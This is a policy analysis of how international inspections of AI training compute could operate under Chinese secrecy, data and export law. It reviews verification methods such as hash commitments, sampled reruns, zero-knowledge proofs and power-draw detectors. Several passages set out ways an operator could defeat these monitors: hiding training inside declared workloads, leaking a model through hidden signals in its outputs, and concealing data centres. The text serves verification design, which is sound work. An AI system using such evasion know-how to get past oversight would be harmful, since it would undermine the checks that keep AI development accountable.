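China's domestic chip output is another sensitive subject. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but outsiders have had to rely largely on such estimates. Inspectors could improve them considerably if they saw serial numbers. Suppose a manufacturer numbers its chips consecutively from 1, and an inspector sees a random sample of 99 whose highest number is 198,000. A standard estimate of total output is:

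198,000 × (1 + 1/99) − 1 ≈ 200,000

The manufacturer could prevent this calculation by using random serial numbers, or the inspectorate could accept coded ones. Even without serial numbers, a national inventory broken down by manufacturer would show how many Chinese chips were in use. American officials could then judge how well their controls were working and where to tighten them.

Some operators may also want to hide foreign chips from their own government. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had issued guidance requiring new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. An operator that kept its Nvidia chips despite the guidance would have a reason to misreport them to a ministry.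 American inspectors would most want to count foreign chips, and government registers might be least reliable for these.

### Likely categories

The table assumes civilian sites with no classified work, and that the ministries adopt the draft catalogue unchanged.

| Information | Likely category | What could make it more sensitive | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total in EFLOPS | None, once published | A breakdown by chip maker and model, which could be a work secret or important data | High |
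| A firm's total | Trade secret at most | The firm operates critical information infrastructure, or its total reveals scarce foreign chips | Fairly high |
| Site-by-site counts with locations | Trade secret for one site; possibly important data for a large set | A near-complete national list, which officials could try to classify as a state secret | Medium for one site, low for a national list |
| Technical detail of a cluster | Trade secret; export-controlled if it includes the listed interconnect or scheduling technology | Designation of the site as critical information infrastructure | Fairly high |

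The site-by-site list is the most difficult case. Someone planning an attack or sabotage could learn much more from a list of every large computing centre than from the national total. Inspectors also need the list more than the total, because they have to know which sites to visit. A regulator could reasonably treat the complete list as important data. Classifying it as a state secret would require a further step, and no public evidence suggests that anyone has taken it.

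Officials would find it harder to justify withholding a company's total. China Mobile and China Telecom have published theirs, and a private developer's total would reveal the same kind of information. The main exception would be a breakdown showing how many foreign chips a company had, which could expose the company to sanctions even if it did little harm to the state.

### What satellites and customs records already reveal

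One could object that keeping hardware secret is mostly futile because outsiders can see it anyway. Large data centres need substations and cooling equipment that commercial satellites can photograph, and customs records show imports of processors and servers. If foreign governments already know where the chips are, China would lose little by confirming their locations.

The objection is strong for the existence and location of the largest sites, many of which local governments have advertised themselves, but much weaker for what is inside them. If a building's cooling and electrical equipment suggest that it can use 14 megawatts, it could hold 10,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. It could also hold slower Chinese chips, ordinary cloud servers or empty racks. An inspector could not learn from satellite images who owned the chips or what share of them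 a developer had rented.

Customs records have different gaps. Smugglers do not declare restricted chips accurately, and Chinese-made accelerators may never cross the border as finished products. Published trade figures also put AI chips in the same broad categories as many other processors. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that their database, compiled from public information, covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. That estimate was for all countries, including several much more open than China.

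The objection has some legal force too, because officials cannot classify information that is already lawfully public. But a foreign estimate does not make the official figure public. If foreign analysts estimate from satellite images that a site holds between 8,000 and 15,000 chips, an exact count would also let them check the accuracy of their methods, which they could then apply to sites that no inspector has visited. A Chinese official would have a poor case for denying that a well-known data centre exists, but could more reasonably refuse to say exactly which chips it contains.

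## How protected information can lawfully be shown to foreigners

Chinese law bans very little disclosure outright, and the state can lift its own bans. A Chinese official who refuses to tell inspectors exactly which chips a data centre contains could lawfully tell them later, if the right body approved. Each category of protected information has its own approver, and only some approvals have a deadline.

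| Category | Who can approve disclosure | Published time limit |
|---|---|---|
| State secret, by declassification | The body that classified it, or its superior | None, apart from a yearly review |
| State secret, supplied in confidence | Not named in the law or its implementing regulations | None |
| Work secret | In most cases, the state organ that produced or obtained it | None |
| Important data | The CAC, through its security assessment | About 57 working days, which the CAC can extend |
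| Core data | No published export procedure | None |
| Restricted technology | The commerce ministry, with the science ministry | About 45 working days |
| Banned technology | Nobody, unless the ministries amend the catalogue | None |
| Trade secret | The holder | None |

Of the 57 days, the provincial office has 5 to check the application, and the CAC then has 7 to accept it and 45 to decide. Officials have 30 working days to review restricted technology and another 15 to issue the licence once the company has signed a contract. A developer whose weights were both important data and restricted technology could wait about 20 weeks if it applied for one approval after the other, or a little over 11 if it applied for both at once.

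### Declassifying a secret or supplying it in confidence

Under Article 24 of the State Secrets Law, a secret lapses when its term ends. Officials must declassify it early if a change to the secrecy catalog removes it or if publication would no longer do harm. Since 2024 they have had to review their secrets every year, whereas before they only had to do so periodically. An official explanation in 蒙城县人民政府's *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024), a county government's summary of the revised law, presents the yearly review as a way to make classifying bodies take more responsibility and to make information easier to use.

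Article 20 offers a more flexible route. If officials cannot set a time limit on a secret's classification, they must set a condition for declassifying it. A ministry that had classified the national breakdown of AI chips could, for example, set the condition that an agreement has entered into force. A contractor that holds a classified file can only propose declassification to the body that classified it.

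Declassification is poorly suited to many inspections because it depends on whether publishing the information would do harm. A cluster's network layout might be safe to show to ten inspectors who had promised secrecy but not to publish online. The state would probably prefer to keep such a file classified and share it in confidence.

Article 37 of the law allows classified information to be shown to foreigners under "relevant state rules". Article 44 of the implementing regulations also requires the organ or unit to review and assess the disclosure, sign a confidentiality agreement, and make sure the recipient follows the secrecy rules. Taking classified material abroad needs separate approval, and top secret material may not leave the country unless the state provides otherwise. An inspector might therefore be able to read a top secret file in China but not take it home.

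### Releasing work secrets, data and technology

The route for work secrets is the least formal. Article 73 of the implementing regulations requires central state organs to list the work secrets in their own sectors and file the lists with the national secrecy administration. The industry ministry could presumably leave the national chip total off its list, or write an exception for inspectors.

For important data and restricted technology, speed depends a good deal on whether officials favour the disclosure. The commerce ministry's temporary registration system provides some early evidence. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, relaying a state-media account, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered and then released or licensed technology abroad within a week of the October announcement. This was registration rather than licensing, and the state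 outlet has an interest in showing that the system works. Still, the account suggests that the ministry can process a leading laboratory's paperwork quickly when it approves of the purpose.

Exporters have to judge for themselves whether they need to register, but in answers reproduced by ITHome, the ministry invites companies with difficulties to consult the two ministries. A developer facing an inspection would be wise to do so. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that a transfer can be an export even if the exporter keeps the intellectual property, so a developer could not avoid the rules by lending its weights to an inspectorate abroad.

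### Requests from foreign enforcement bodies

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. The rule covers all data, not just important data, so giving such a body even a harmless total of chip-hours would need approval. A company that breaks the rule can be fined 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its licence.

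Whether a treaty inspectorate counts as a foreign law-enforcement body under Article 36 depends mostly on who sends the inspectors. The article uses 外国 ("of a foreign country"), whereas the State Secrets Law uses the broader 境外 ("outside the border") for recipients of secrets. An international organisation that China had joined would not belong to a foreign country in the ordinary sense, and its staff would report on compliance instead of prosecuting anyone. Article 36 therefore probably would not cover it.

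Inspectors from the US Commerce Department are a harder case. The department enforces American export controls, and what its staff learned about a company's chips could lead to the company being prosecuted or put on a sanctions list. A Chinese official could reasonably treat the inspectors as law enforcement even if they came under an AI agreement. The same problem would arise if a multilateral inspectorate passed its raw findings to member governments.

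Article 36 also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to law and the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. An agreement could therefore name the Chinese authority that receives requests and include its advance approval for specified records. Otherwise, a company might not know whom to ask, because the article does not identify the competent authority.

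### Does showing something inside China count as an export?

Inspectors could try to avoid the export rules by doing all their work in China. How far this helps depends on the regime.

For state secrets, working in China avoids only the extra rules on taking classified material across the border. Article 37 covers supply to foreign recipients and to organisations that foreign bodies have set up in China, so a permanent inspection office in Beijing would need the same approval as one in Vienna.

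The CAC's guidance on security assessments counts two main situations as outbound data transfers: sending data abroad, and letting a foreign institution, organisation or individual view, retrieve or download data kept in China. Remote access from an inspectorate's headquarters clearly falls under the second. The position is less clear for an inspector reading a log on the developer's own screen in Shanghai, because the inspector is in China but the institution receiving the information is abroad. A 2017 draft of a national guideline would have covered data given to someone inside China who was outside Chinese jurisdiction, which would seem to include an inspector with immunity. The draft never took effect, but it shows that officials have considered the problem.

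Export law has two tests, and one comes from the regulations on technology imports and exports, which govern the catalogue. These regulations cover the transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Letting an inspector watch a restricted model run in Hangzhou does not look like any of these. An official would have a much stronger argument that technology had left the country if the inspector took home a copy of the weights, or detailed notes on how the developer trained the model.

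The Export Control Law of 2020, which governs military, nuclear and dual-use items, is stricter. It also restricts Chinese citizens and companies from providing controlled items to foreign organisations and individuals anywhere, so handing a foreigner a controlled file in Shanghai can need a licence. Akin notes that the October draft on AI models is outside the dual-use regime. If the government later moved frontier weights onto the dual-use list, inspections inside China would lose much of their legal advantage.

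### How treaties enter Chinese law

A treaty would not automatically override any of these rules. China's constitution does not rank treaties against domestic statutes. Some statutes, such as the Civil Procedure Law, give treaties priority in a conflict, but the State Secrets Law has no such clause. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 commits China to carrying out its treaties in good faith, but also requires that doing so not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. An official who opposed an inspection could cite that requirement.

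Under the 1990 law on treaty procedure, agreements that conflict with Chinese statutes need ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The committee also passed the State Secrets Law and the Data Security Law, so it could amend them at the same time. It might not have to, because the secrecy rules leave much of the detail to "relevant state rules", and the government could write rules for AI inspections without amending the law.

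An informal understanding, such as the "joint guardrails" Trump announced, would be weaker. Without ratification, Chinese agencies would have no new legal duty to cooperate, and every disclosure would still depend on existing approvals.

### Inspections that China already accepts

China already admits foreign inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The State Council issued its regulation on controlled chemicals in December 1995, a year before the legislature approved ratification of the convention. Companies must tell Chinese regulators which listed chemicals they make or use and for what purpose. The industry ministry, which now hosts China's national authority for the convention, passes declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Chinese officials receive the OPCW's inspectors and accompany them to the plant.

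The convention lets an inspected state take the measures it considers necessary to protect confidential information, provided that it still demonstrates compliance. The state can also reject individual inspectors in advance. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. These arrangements are quite similar to those in Article 44 of the implementing regulations, which now requires a review of the recipient and a confidentiality agreement.

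China has more control over nuclear inspections. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it does not have to accept safeguards on its facilities, but it has had a voluntary agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1989. China offers a list of civilian facilities, the IAEA selects some, and China can withdraw a facility from the list. The China Atomic Energy Authority deals with the IAEA. For selected facilities, China supplies design information and accounts of nuclear material. Domestic regulations from 1987 require operators that hold nuclear material to classify and protect secret documents about it.

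The IAEA's model safeguards agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises. Inspectors can examine the documents there and return to them later, but the state does not have to send copies to the agency. A similar clause would suit training code or a cluster's network layout.

The closest precedent for chips is the checking of goods that Chinese companies import under US export controls. Since 2004 China's commerce ministry has arranged for American officials to visit these companies and check that the goods are where they should be. Cooperation was slow for years. In October 2022 the US government announced that it would restrict companies if their government prevented a check for more than 60 days, and by December it had removed more than 20 Chinese companies from a watch list after successful checks. So China has let foreign officials verify the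 location of controlled hardware, with its own ministry as host, when refusing would clearly have hurt Chinese companies' business.

None of these arrangements involves anything quite like model weights. Anyone who copies a weights file has the whole product, which isn't true of an inspector who walks through a chemical plant. The precedents are good evidence that China could host inspectors for chips and data centres, but rather weak evidence that it would hand over weights.

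### Can Beijing simply decide?

Someone could object that the legal categories don't deserve this much attention. The law puts the Communist Party in charge of secrecy work, officials can classify new matters or declassify old ones, and the same leadership directs the ministries that write the export and data rules. On this view, officials will release the information if the leaders want an agreement and find a reason to withhold it if they don't.

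The history of audit inspections supports the objection. For more than a decade, China refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing secrecy among other grounds. A 2020 US law then put those companies at risk of removal from American exchanges. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, American staff examined audit files in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December their agency reported complete access for the first time. The State Secrets Law had not changed, and the revised secrecy rules for overseas listings came out only the following February.

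But the category of the files also mattered in this case. Chinese regulators maintained that audit files should not normally contain state secrets, so the securities regulator could negotiate access without asking anyone to declassify military or scientific material. If the files had been state secrets, the bodies that classified them would also have had a say.

The objection holds for China's decision to join an agreement but not for what would happen afterwards, because leaders can't review every log and the category determines which agency can refuse access. The commerce ministry has to consider exporters' interests and has already promised easier licensing for several kinds of AI cooperation. A military body that had classified a model would have much less reason to agree. The leadership could overrule either, but an inspectorate would first have to get the dispute to that level.

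The category of the information also determines what individuals risk. An engineer who hands over a commercial log without the right data approval exposes the company mainly to fines. Under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, unlawfully supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreigners normally carries 5 to 10 years in prison, and can carry a life sentence in especially serious cases. Officials face discipline if a wrong classification or a careless review before publication leads to a leak. Even if the leadership favoured disclosure, engineers and officials would reasonably refuse to act on a speech or a newspaper report, and would wait for a written order covering the specific file.

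Delays make inspections less effective. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives 48 hours' notice for routine inspections of plants that handle some of the more dangerous chemicals. This works because China settled the legal questions beforehand. If an AI inspectorate found a gap in a site's power readings and the CAC took its full 57 working days to release the matching logs, the inspectorate would wait about 80 calendar days. In that time, the 10,000-chip cluster in the first section's example could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly enough to repeat the declared training run.

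## Which verification methods avoid handing over protected material

If an inspectorate could check a log without receiving it, it would not have to wait 57 working days for the log. Engineers have proposed several ways to do this, and some other checks need nothing from inside China. The table orders the main methods by how much information the inspector receives. It assumes a civilian site whose operator has not been notified that it holds important data.

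| What reaches the inspector | What it can establish | Chinese category it could touch | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from inside China: satellite images, power estimates, trade data | That a large site exists, and roughly how much power it could use | None | In use for other treaties |
| Published weights and papers | Number of parameters, abilities, a rough training total | None, once public | Available now |
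| Declared totals | A figure that later evidence could contradict | Trade secret at most for one developer; possibly a work secret if a ministry supplies it | Available now |
| A model's answers over an API | What the model can do | Usually none | Available now |
| Cryptographic fingerprints of weights or logs | That nobody changed a record after filing it | Probably none | Standard technique, tested on fairly small training runs |
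| A yes or no from equipment in China | Whether a run or site kept to an agreed limit | Possibly the answer itself | Designs and small experiments |
| The logs, code or weights | Nearly everything about a declared run | Any of them | Technically simple, legally hardest |

### Checks from outside the site

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Governments could use five of them without the other side's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, power monitoring, customs data and financial records. Infrared images are promising because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. Analysts can also roughly estimate a site's computation from its power use, though this may catch only large violations. An operator could try to hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its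 heat into a large body of water or putting it inside a power plant.

Commercial images and foreign customs records fall under no protected category in Chinese law. Wasil and colleagues mention espionage as one way to get grid data, but anyone in China who helped would risk prosecution under the Counterespionage Law. An inspectorate would do better to ask openly for each site's monthly electricity total.

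Inspectors can test published weights freely, but to estimate total training compute they have to rely on the developer's own token count, as in the earlier check on DeepSeek-V3. Declared totals also prove little by themselves. They are useful mainly because they commit the developer to a figure that a later check could contradict.

The draft export catalogue would still allow inspectors abroad to query a restricted model through an API. However, the model's outputs are weak evidence of how much computation was used to train it, because a smaller training run with better data can produce an equally capable model.

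An inspectorate could check whether API answers came from the declared weights by saving a few hundred of them and later having a secure computer in China, loaded with those weights, try to reproduce them. Only the result of the comparison would need to leave the country. Many systems already produce exactly the same output when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are identical, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which adds that DeepSeek has published software for doing this at scale.

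### Hash commitments and sampled recomputation

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a standard formula produces from a file of any size. Changing one digit in the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore keep a checkpoint in Hangzhou and send only its hash to inspectors in Vienna on the day it saves the checkpoint. If the developer later shows an inspector a different checkpoint, its hash will not match the one sent to Vienna.

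An inspector could work out a short record from its hash by guessing. If a developer hashed only its chip count, for example, the inspector could hash every number up to a million and find the match almost immediately. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it. The hash is then probably general data at most, though the number and timing of the hashes could still show when the developer was training.

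A hash proves only that a record has not changed, so a developer could file the hash of a false record. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes to deal with this by rerunning parts of the training:

1. At random moments, software built into the chips saves a copy of the weights in memory and records its hash.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its data, settings and regular checkpoints, and gives inspectors a hash of it.
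3. Inspectors choose some stretches of the run, each between two checkpoints.
4. The developer loads the starting checkpoint, code and data for each stretch into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
5. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, reruns the stretch and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
6. Inspectors learn whether the tests succeeded, but never see the files.

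If the trusted cluster were in China, checkpoints and source code would not have to leave the country. The developer would still want written approval to load them onto a jointly controlled machine.

Small rounding differences between chips accumulate, so the rerun will not match the original exactly. The cluster accepts a result if the distance between the two sets of weights is below an agreed tolerance. The scheme in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), designed for customers of commercial AI services, likewise requires hashes to match exactly but allows small differences in recomputed numbers. A tolerance that is too loose would let some cheating go undetected, while one that is too tight would produce false accusations.

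Inspectors don't have to rerun much. If they choose the stretches at random:

chance of catching a false record = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number checked)

If 5% of the stretches are false, checking 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. The developer must file its hashes before it learns which stretches the inspectors will choose. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme for outsourced training, has the same rule, but it doesn't keep the data private once a dispute begins. The trusted cluster is meant to do that.

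*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) is the best recent test of commitments with replay. Its system records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every update and replays some updates at random. Liu and Sharma tried it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the 2-billion-parameter reference run, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The low overhead is encouraging, but the security is less so, because the practical version relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot forge or alter this program, but a government's hackers might well be able to.

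Forged transcripts are a more basic problem. According to Shavit, researchers have repeatedly fooled earlier versions of this kind of check, and no provably secure version is known. A state might even use more computing power on the forgery than on the original run. Recording the data and settings at the start makes forgery harder, because the developer does not yet know which weights the chips will save.

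### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer shows mathematically that it carried out a stated calculation, and the inspector checks the proof without seeing the weights or data. Neither side needs a trusted cluster. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main steps:

- The developer rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations.
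- It commits to the weights and the intermediate values, so that it cannot change them later.
- It answers random challenges about long sums, which make up most of a neural network's arithmetic. Each round halves the number of terms still in question, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A false sum almost certainly leads to an inconsistent answer.
- For functions that are awkward to write as equations, it proves that every input and output it used appears in an agreed table.

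Checking such a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes far longer. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model takes nearly 15 minutes on one data-centre chip. Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If that ratio applied to the 90-day run in the first section, proving every step on the same cluster would take about 250 years.

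Memory is also a constraint, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total and has to process the model one layer at a time to fit on a chip.

The computation needed to prove inference, meaning the use of a finished model, may be falling quickly. One company claims to prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100, though Xia and colleagues note that the claim comes from a blog post without peer review. Even if the claim is right, it does not make proofs of frontier training practical.

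*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs the auditor chooses. It does not prove every training step, so the work required does not grow with the length of training. Xia and colleagues put the time at about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but they estimated this by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results. The more important limitation for an AI agreement is that a model's performance does not show how much computation the developer used.

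Zero-knowledge proofs are probably the easiest of the technical methods to reconcile with Chinese law, because the weights and logs never leave the developer's control. But they are the furthest from being usable on a frontier training run, and a proof covers only the calculation the developer chose to declare.

### Monitoring chips, cables and power

To rule out undeclared work at a known site, inspectors need evidence from the hardware itself. Three sources are possible.

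In Shavit's design, inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and look for signs of tampering. They then compare the hashes stored on each chip with the developer's transcripts. The operator can bring the chips to a neutral site if it does not want inspectors in its data centre.

Shavit calculates that about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP by an operator with 100,000 chips. This assumes that each chip saves its weights every ten days on average. The 90% chance applies only to runs at least twice the trigger size that inspectors set. To catch runs of 10^26 FLOP, they would have to set the trigger at 5 × 10^25, which would require roughly 150 inspections a year.

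That workload is manageable, but many existing chips lack the necessary security features. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates this approach as potentially the most informative but warns that insecure chips might need replacing.

**Cables.** Cankaya and colleagues would place a device on every data link between the cluster and the outside world. The device would rewrite the parts of each message that could hide a signal, forward each message at a fixed time and hash its contents. The verifier would receive only the hashes. It could later challenge the developer to load the matching data into a secure facility for checking.

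This method makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it does not stop the work itself. A model's answers to customers can also carry hidden information, because an operator has a little freedom in choosing each word. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

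At that rate an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Replaying the answers more exactly would reduce the leak. So far the device exists only as a design with a small software simulation.

A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector based on this difference, using 23.4 hours of current recorded by a probe clamped around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. The detector was built only from examples of permitted work and was meant to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

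These results are impressive but come from one chip and a model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson did not test the disguise that reduced detection most in earlier studies, to 43% in one of them. The detector also depends heavily on honest recordings of permitted work. When training made up about 5% of the recordings he used to set the alarm level, the detector missed one hidden run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

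*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies the same problem for a whole site, but it uses a mathematical model of power use instead of measurements, so it is weaker evidence that the method would work in a real data centre.

On-site equipment could analyse the detailed power readings and report only an alarm, which would be much easier for a regulator to approve than releasing the readings.

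### Information barriers and managed access

An information barrier measures something sensitive and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. Nuclear experts developed the idea for warheads because a state might let inspectors confirm that a warhead is real but could not let them learn its design. In a simple version, a detector measures radiation from a closed container and a computer turns on a green or red light. The computer could leak the measurement to the inspector, or the host could rig the light.

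In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without ever recording the secret measurement. It uses one warhead, called the template, that both sides accept as genuine. One bank of detectors sits behind the template and another behind the warhead under test. The host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total, and then fires neutrons through both warheads.

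Suppose a genuine warhead should let 3,000 neutrons through to one detector. The host starts that detector at 7,000 counts, so it finishes at about 10,000, like all the others. The inspector sees a uniform image with no information about the warhead's shape. If a fake lets 3,600 neutrons through, the detector finishes at about 10,600. Random variation at this level is about 100 counts, so the extra 600 is easy to detect.

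A host who chose starting counts to suit the fake would have at most an even chance of fooling the inspector, because the inspector decides at random which bank of detectors goes behind which warhead. Over ten rounds the chance falls below one in a thousand. Researchers including Glaser and Goldston later demonstrated the comparison on metal cubes.

Training logs can't be tested with neutrons as warheads can, but the same order of steps works well. The developer commits to its records, and then the inspector chooses at random what to test. Kimpson compares his recordings of permitted work to a warhead template, since both are useful only if the inspector can be sure they are authentic.

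An information barrier for AI could be a trusted cluster that reads the full logs, calculates the total FLOP and shows inspectors only whether the total is below the limit. Because inspectors would not view the logs, the developer would have a good argument that only the result was a data export needing approval.

Some checks will still need human inspectors, for example to look for hidden cables. Managed access means letting them in while limiting what they can see. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has rules for this in challenge inspections, which one member can request if it suspects another of cheating. The inspected state may cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers. It may also let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all, and restrict sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present.

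Developers could use similar rules for code and logs. An inspector might read randomly chosen files on the developer's screen, with dataset names hidden. This would verify much more than a hash could, but it would also expose trade secrets and possibly important data, and might require several approvals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. In China, relying on that access would make the legal problem harder.

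### A worked case: no run above 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the 10,000-chip cluster in the first section is in a civilian data centre in China. Its developer declares one 90-day training run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and says the cluster spent the other 275 days of the year answering customers' requests. Inspectors want to confirm that no run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but the logs must stay on site.

At peak speed the cluster's chips could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so the chip count cannot rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP. It could rule one out at a smaller site, because reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 3,200 of these chips even at full speed. However, several sites might work together, or a run might last longer than a year.

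The simplest way for the developer to cheat would be to continue the declared run in secret. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take another 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 200 days at the cluster's usual speed. The developer would then have to falsify nearly three quarters of the records for the other 275 days, and a violation that large is much easier to find by sampling than a small one.

Every hour, the developer sends the inspectorate a hash of that hour's records. Training records include a checkpoint, the code and the data. Records of customer requests include the inputs, the outputs and the model's weights. If each checkpoint took up 10 terabytes, the developer would have to store about 22,000 terabytes of checkpoints for the 90-day run.

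One method is to rerun a sample of the developer's work. At the end of the year, inspectors randomly choose 30 hours of training and 5 hours of customer requests, and a trusted cluster in the same building reruns them. If 10% of the training records were false, the 30 samples would have about a 96% chance of revealing it. If the developer had hidden 200 days of training among the customer requests, the 5 samples would miss it about 0.15% of the time. The 35 hours of work come to 350,000 chip-hours, so a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need about 15 days.

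A developer could declare genuine customer requests that kept the chips busy for only part of each hour and train a model in the remaining time. The trusted cluster therefore has to measure how much computing the declared work needed and compare it with how much the site's power use would allow.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss, as a share of the machine's declared peak capacity. The share is large because operators control how much energy each operation uses. The table applies the paper's shares to this cluster.

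| What inspectors have | Hidden work they cannot exclude, as a share of peak capacity | For 10,000 chips over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter alone, worst case | 1.16 | 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Power meter alone, against a particular cheating schedule | At least 0.41 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Power meter with reruns and the tightest other restrictions | 0.059 | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first share can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

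Inspectors could rule out a run above the limit under the tightest restrictions, but not with only a power meter. Under those restrictions, the declared run would total about 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, half the limit, even if all the possible hidden work had gone into it.

A developer might report one long training run as several short ones. To prevent this, Shavit suggests requiring every new run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. An agreement could also allow a run to start from an earlier checkpoint, provided its total included the computation used to produce that checkpoint. The trusted cluster would keep those totals from year to year.

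The inspectorate already has the hashes, so it then learns only that no run at the site exceeded 10^26 FLOP. All checkpoints, code and logs stay in the building.

Larger clusters leave less margin. With about 54,000 of the same chips, inspectors could not rule out 10^26 FLOP of hidden work in a year, even under the tightest restrictions. They would then need better power measurements or data from inside the cluster's network. Nobody appears to have tested all these steps together on a frontier-scale cluster, and Kimpson and colleagues' shares may differ for newer or Chinese chips.

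### Could the yes-or-no answer be secret?

A Chinese official might object that even a yes-or-no answer reveals something about the country's technological strength. This concern is reasonable if inspectors can keep asking, because twenty yes-or-no questions about different thresholds could narrow a total down to about one part in a million. An agreement should therefore fix in advance the question and how often inspectors can ask it.

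The objection is much weaker for a single fixed question. If China had publicly promised that no run would exceed 10^26 FLOP, a yes would show the inspectorate only that China was keeping its promise. A no would be sensitive, but finding violations is the purpose of the agreement. A site whose equipment often failed to return an answer would also attract suspicion, even if it was compliant.

The objection is strongest for classified military clusters, where the site's existence or size may already be secret. The military body that classified the information would have to approve the answer before anyone installed the equipment.

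### Who would trust the equipment?

Each side has reason to suspect equipment the other has built. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, after American legislators proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Chinese officials would probably be at least as suspicious of American chips that reported to an inspectorate. American inspectors would have similar doubts about Huawei chips.

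One way to deter tampering with inspection devices is to build more than the inspection needs. Each side picks some at random to take apart, and the rest go into use. Tampering with any device then risks discovery, though taking devices apart may not reveal a very small change to a chip's circuits. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

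One proposed design tries to avoid handing over protected material. Each side supplies the parts it has to rely on, and passive optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's parts send. The Chinese operator can therefore confirm that only hashes leave the building. When the device needs a random number, each side contributes one and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result.

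This works well for cables, but the trusted cluster is harder because it has to hold real weights. Inspectors could choose its chips at random from the developer's own stock, and the developer could keep the storage drives afterwards. Inspectors would still need a way to trust that the chips had calculated the result correctly, perhaps by first giving them test problems with known answers.

### Sites that nobody declared

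None of the equipment above can detect a data centre where it isn't installed. Completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 7,900 chips at the speed in the worked case. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would need about 11 megawatts, which many factories and ordinary data centres also use. Such a site could easily be missed in satellite images.

Shavit would address this by tracking chips from the factory and keeping a register of who owns each one. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, so counting new chips is more practical than searching for buildings. But the register would have to include China's own factories, whose output is sensitive because of sanctions. It would also miss smuggled chips and many that companies bought before it began.

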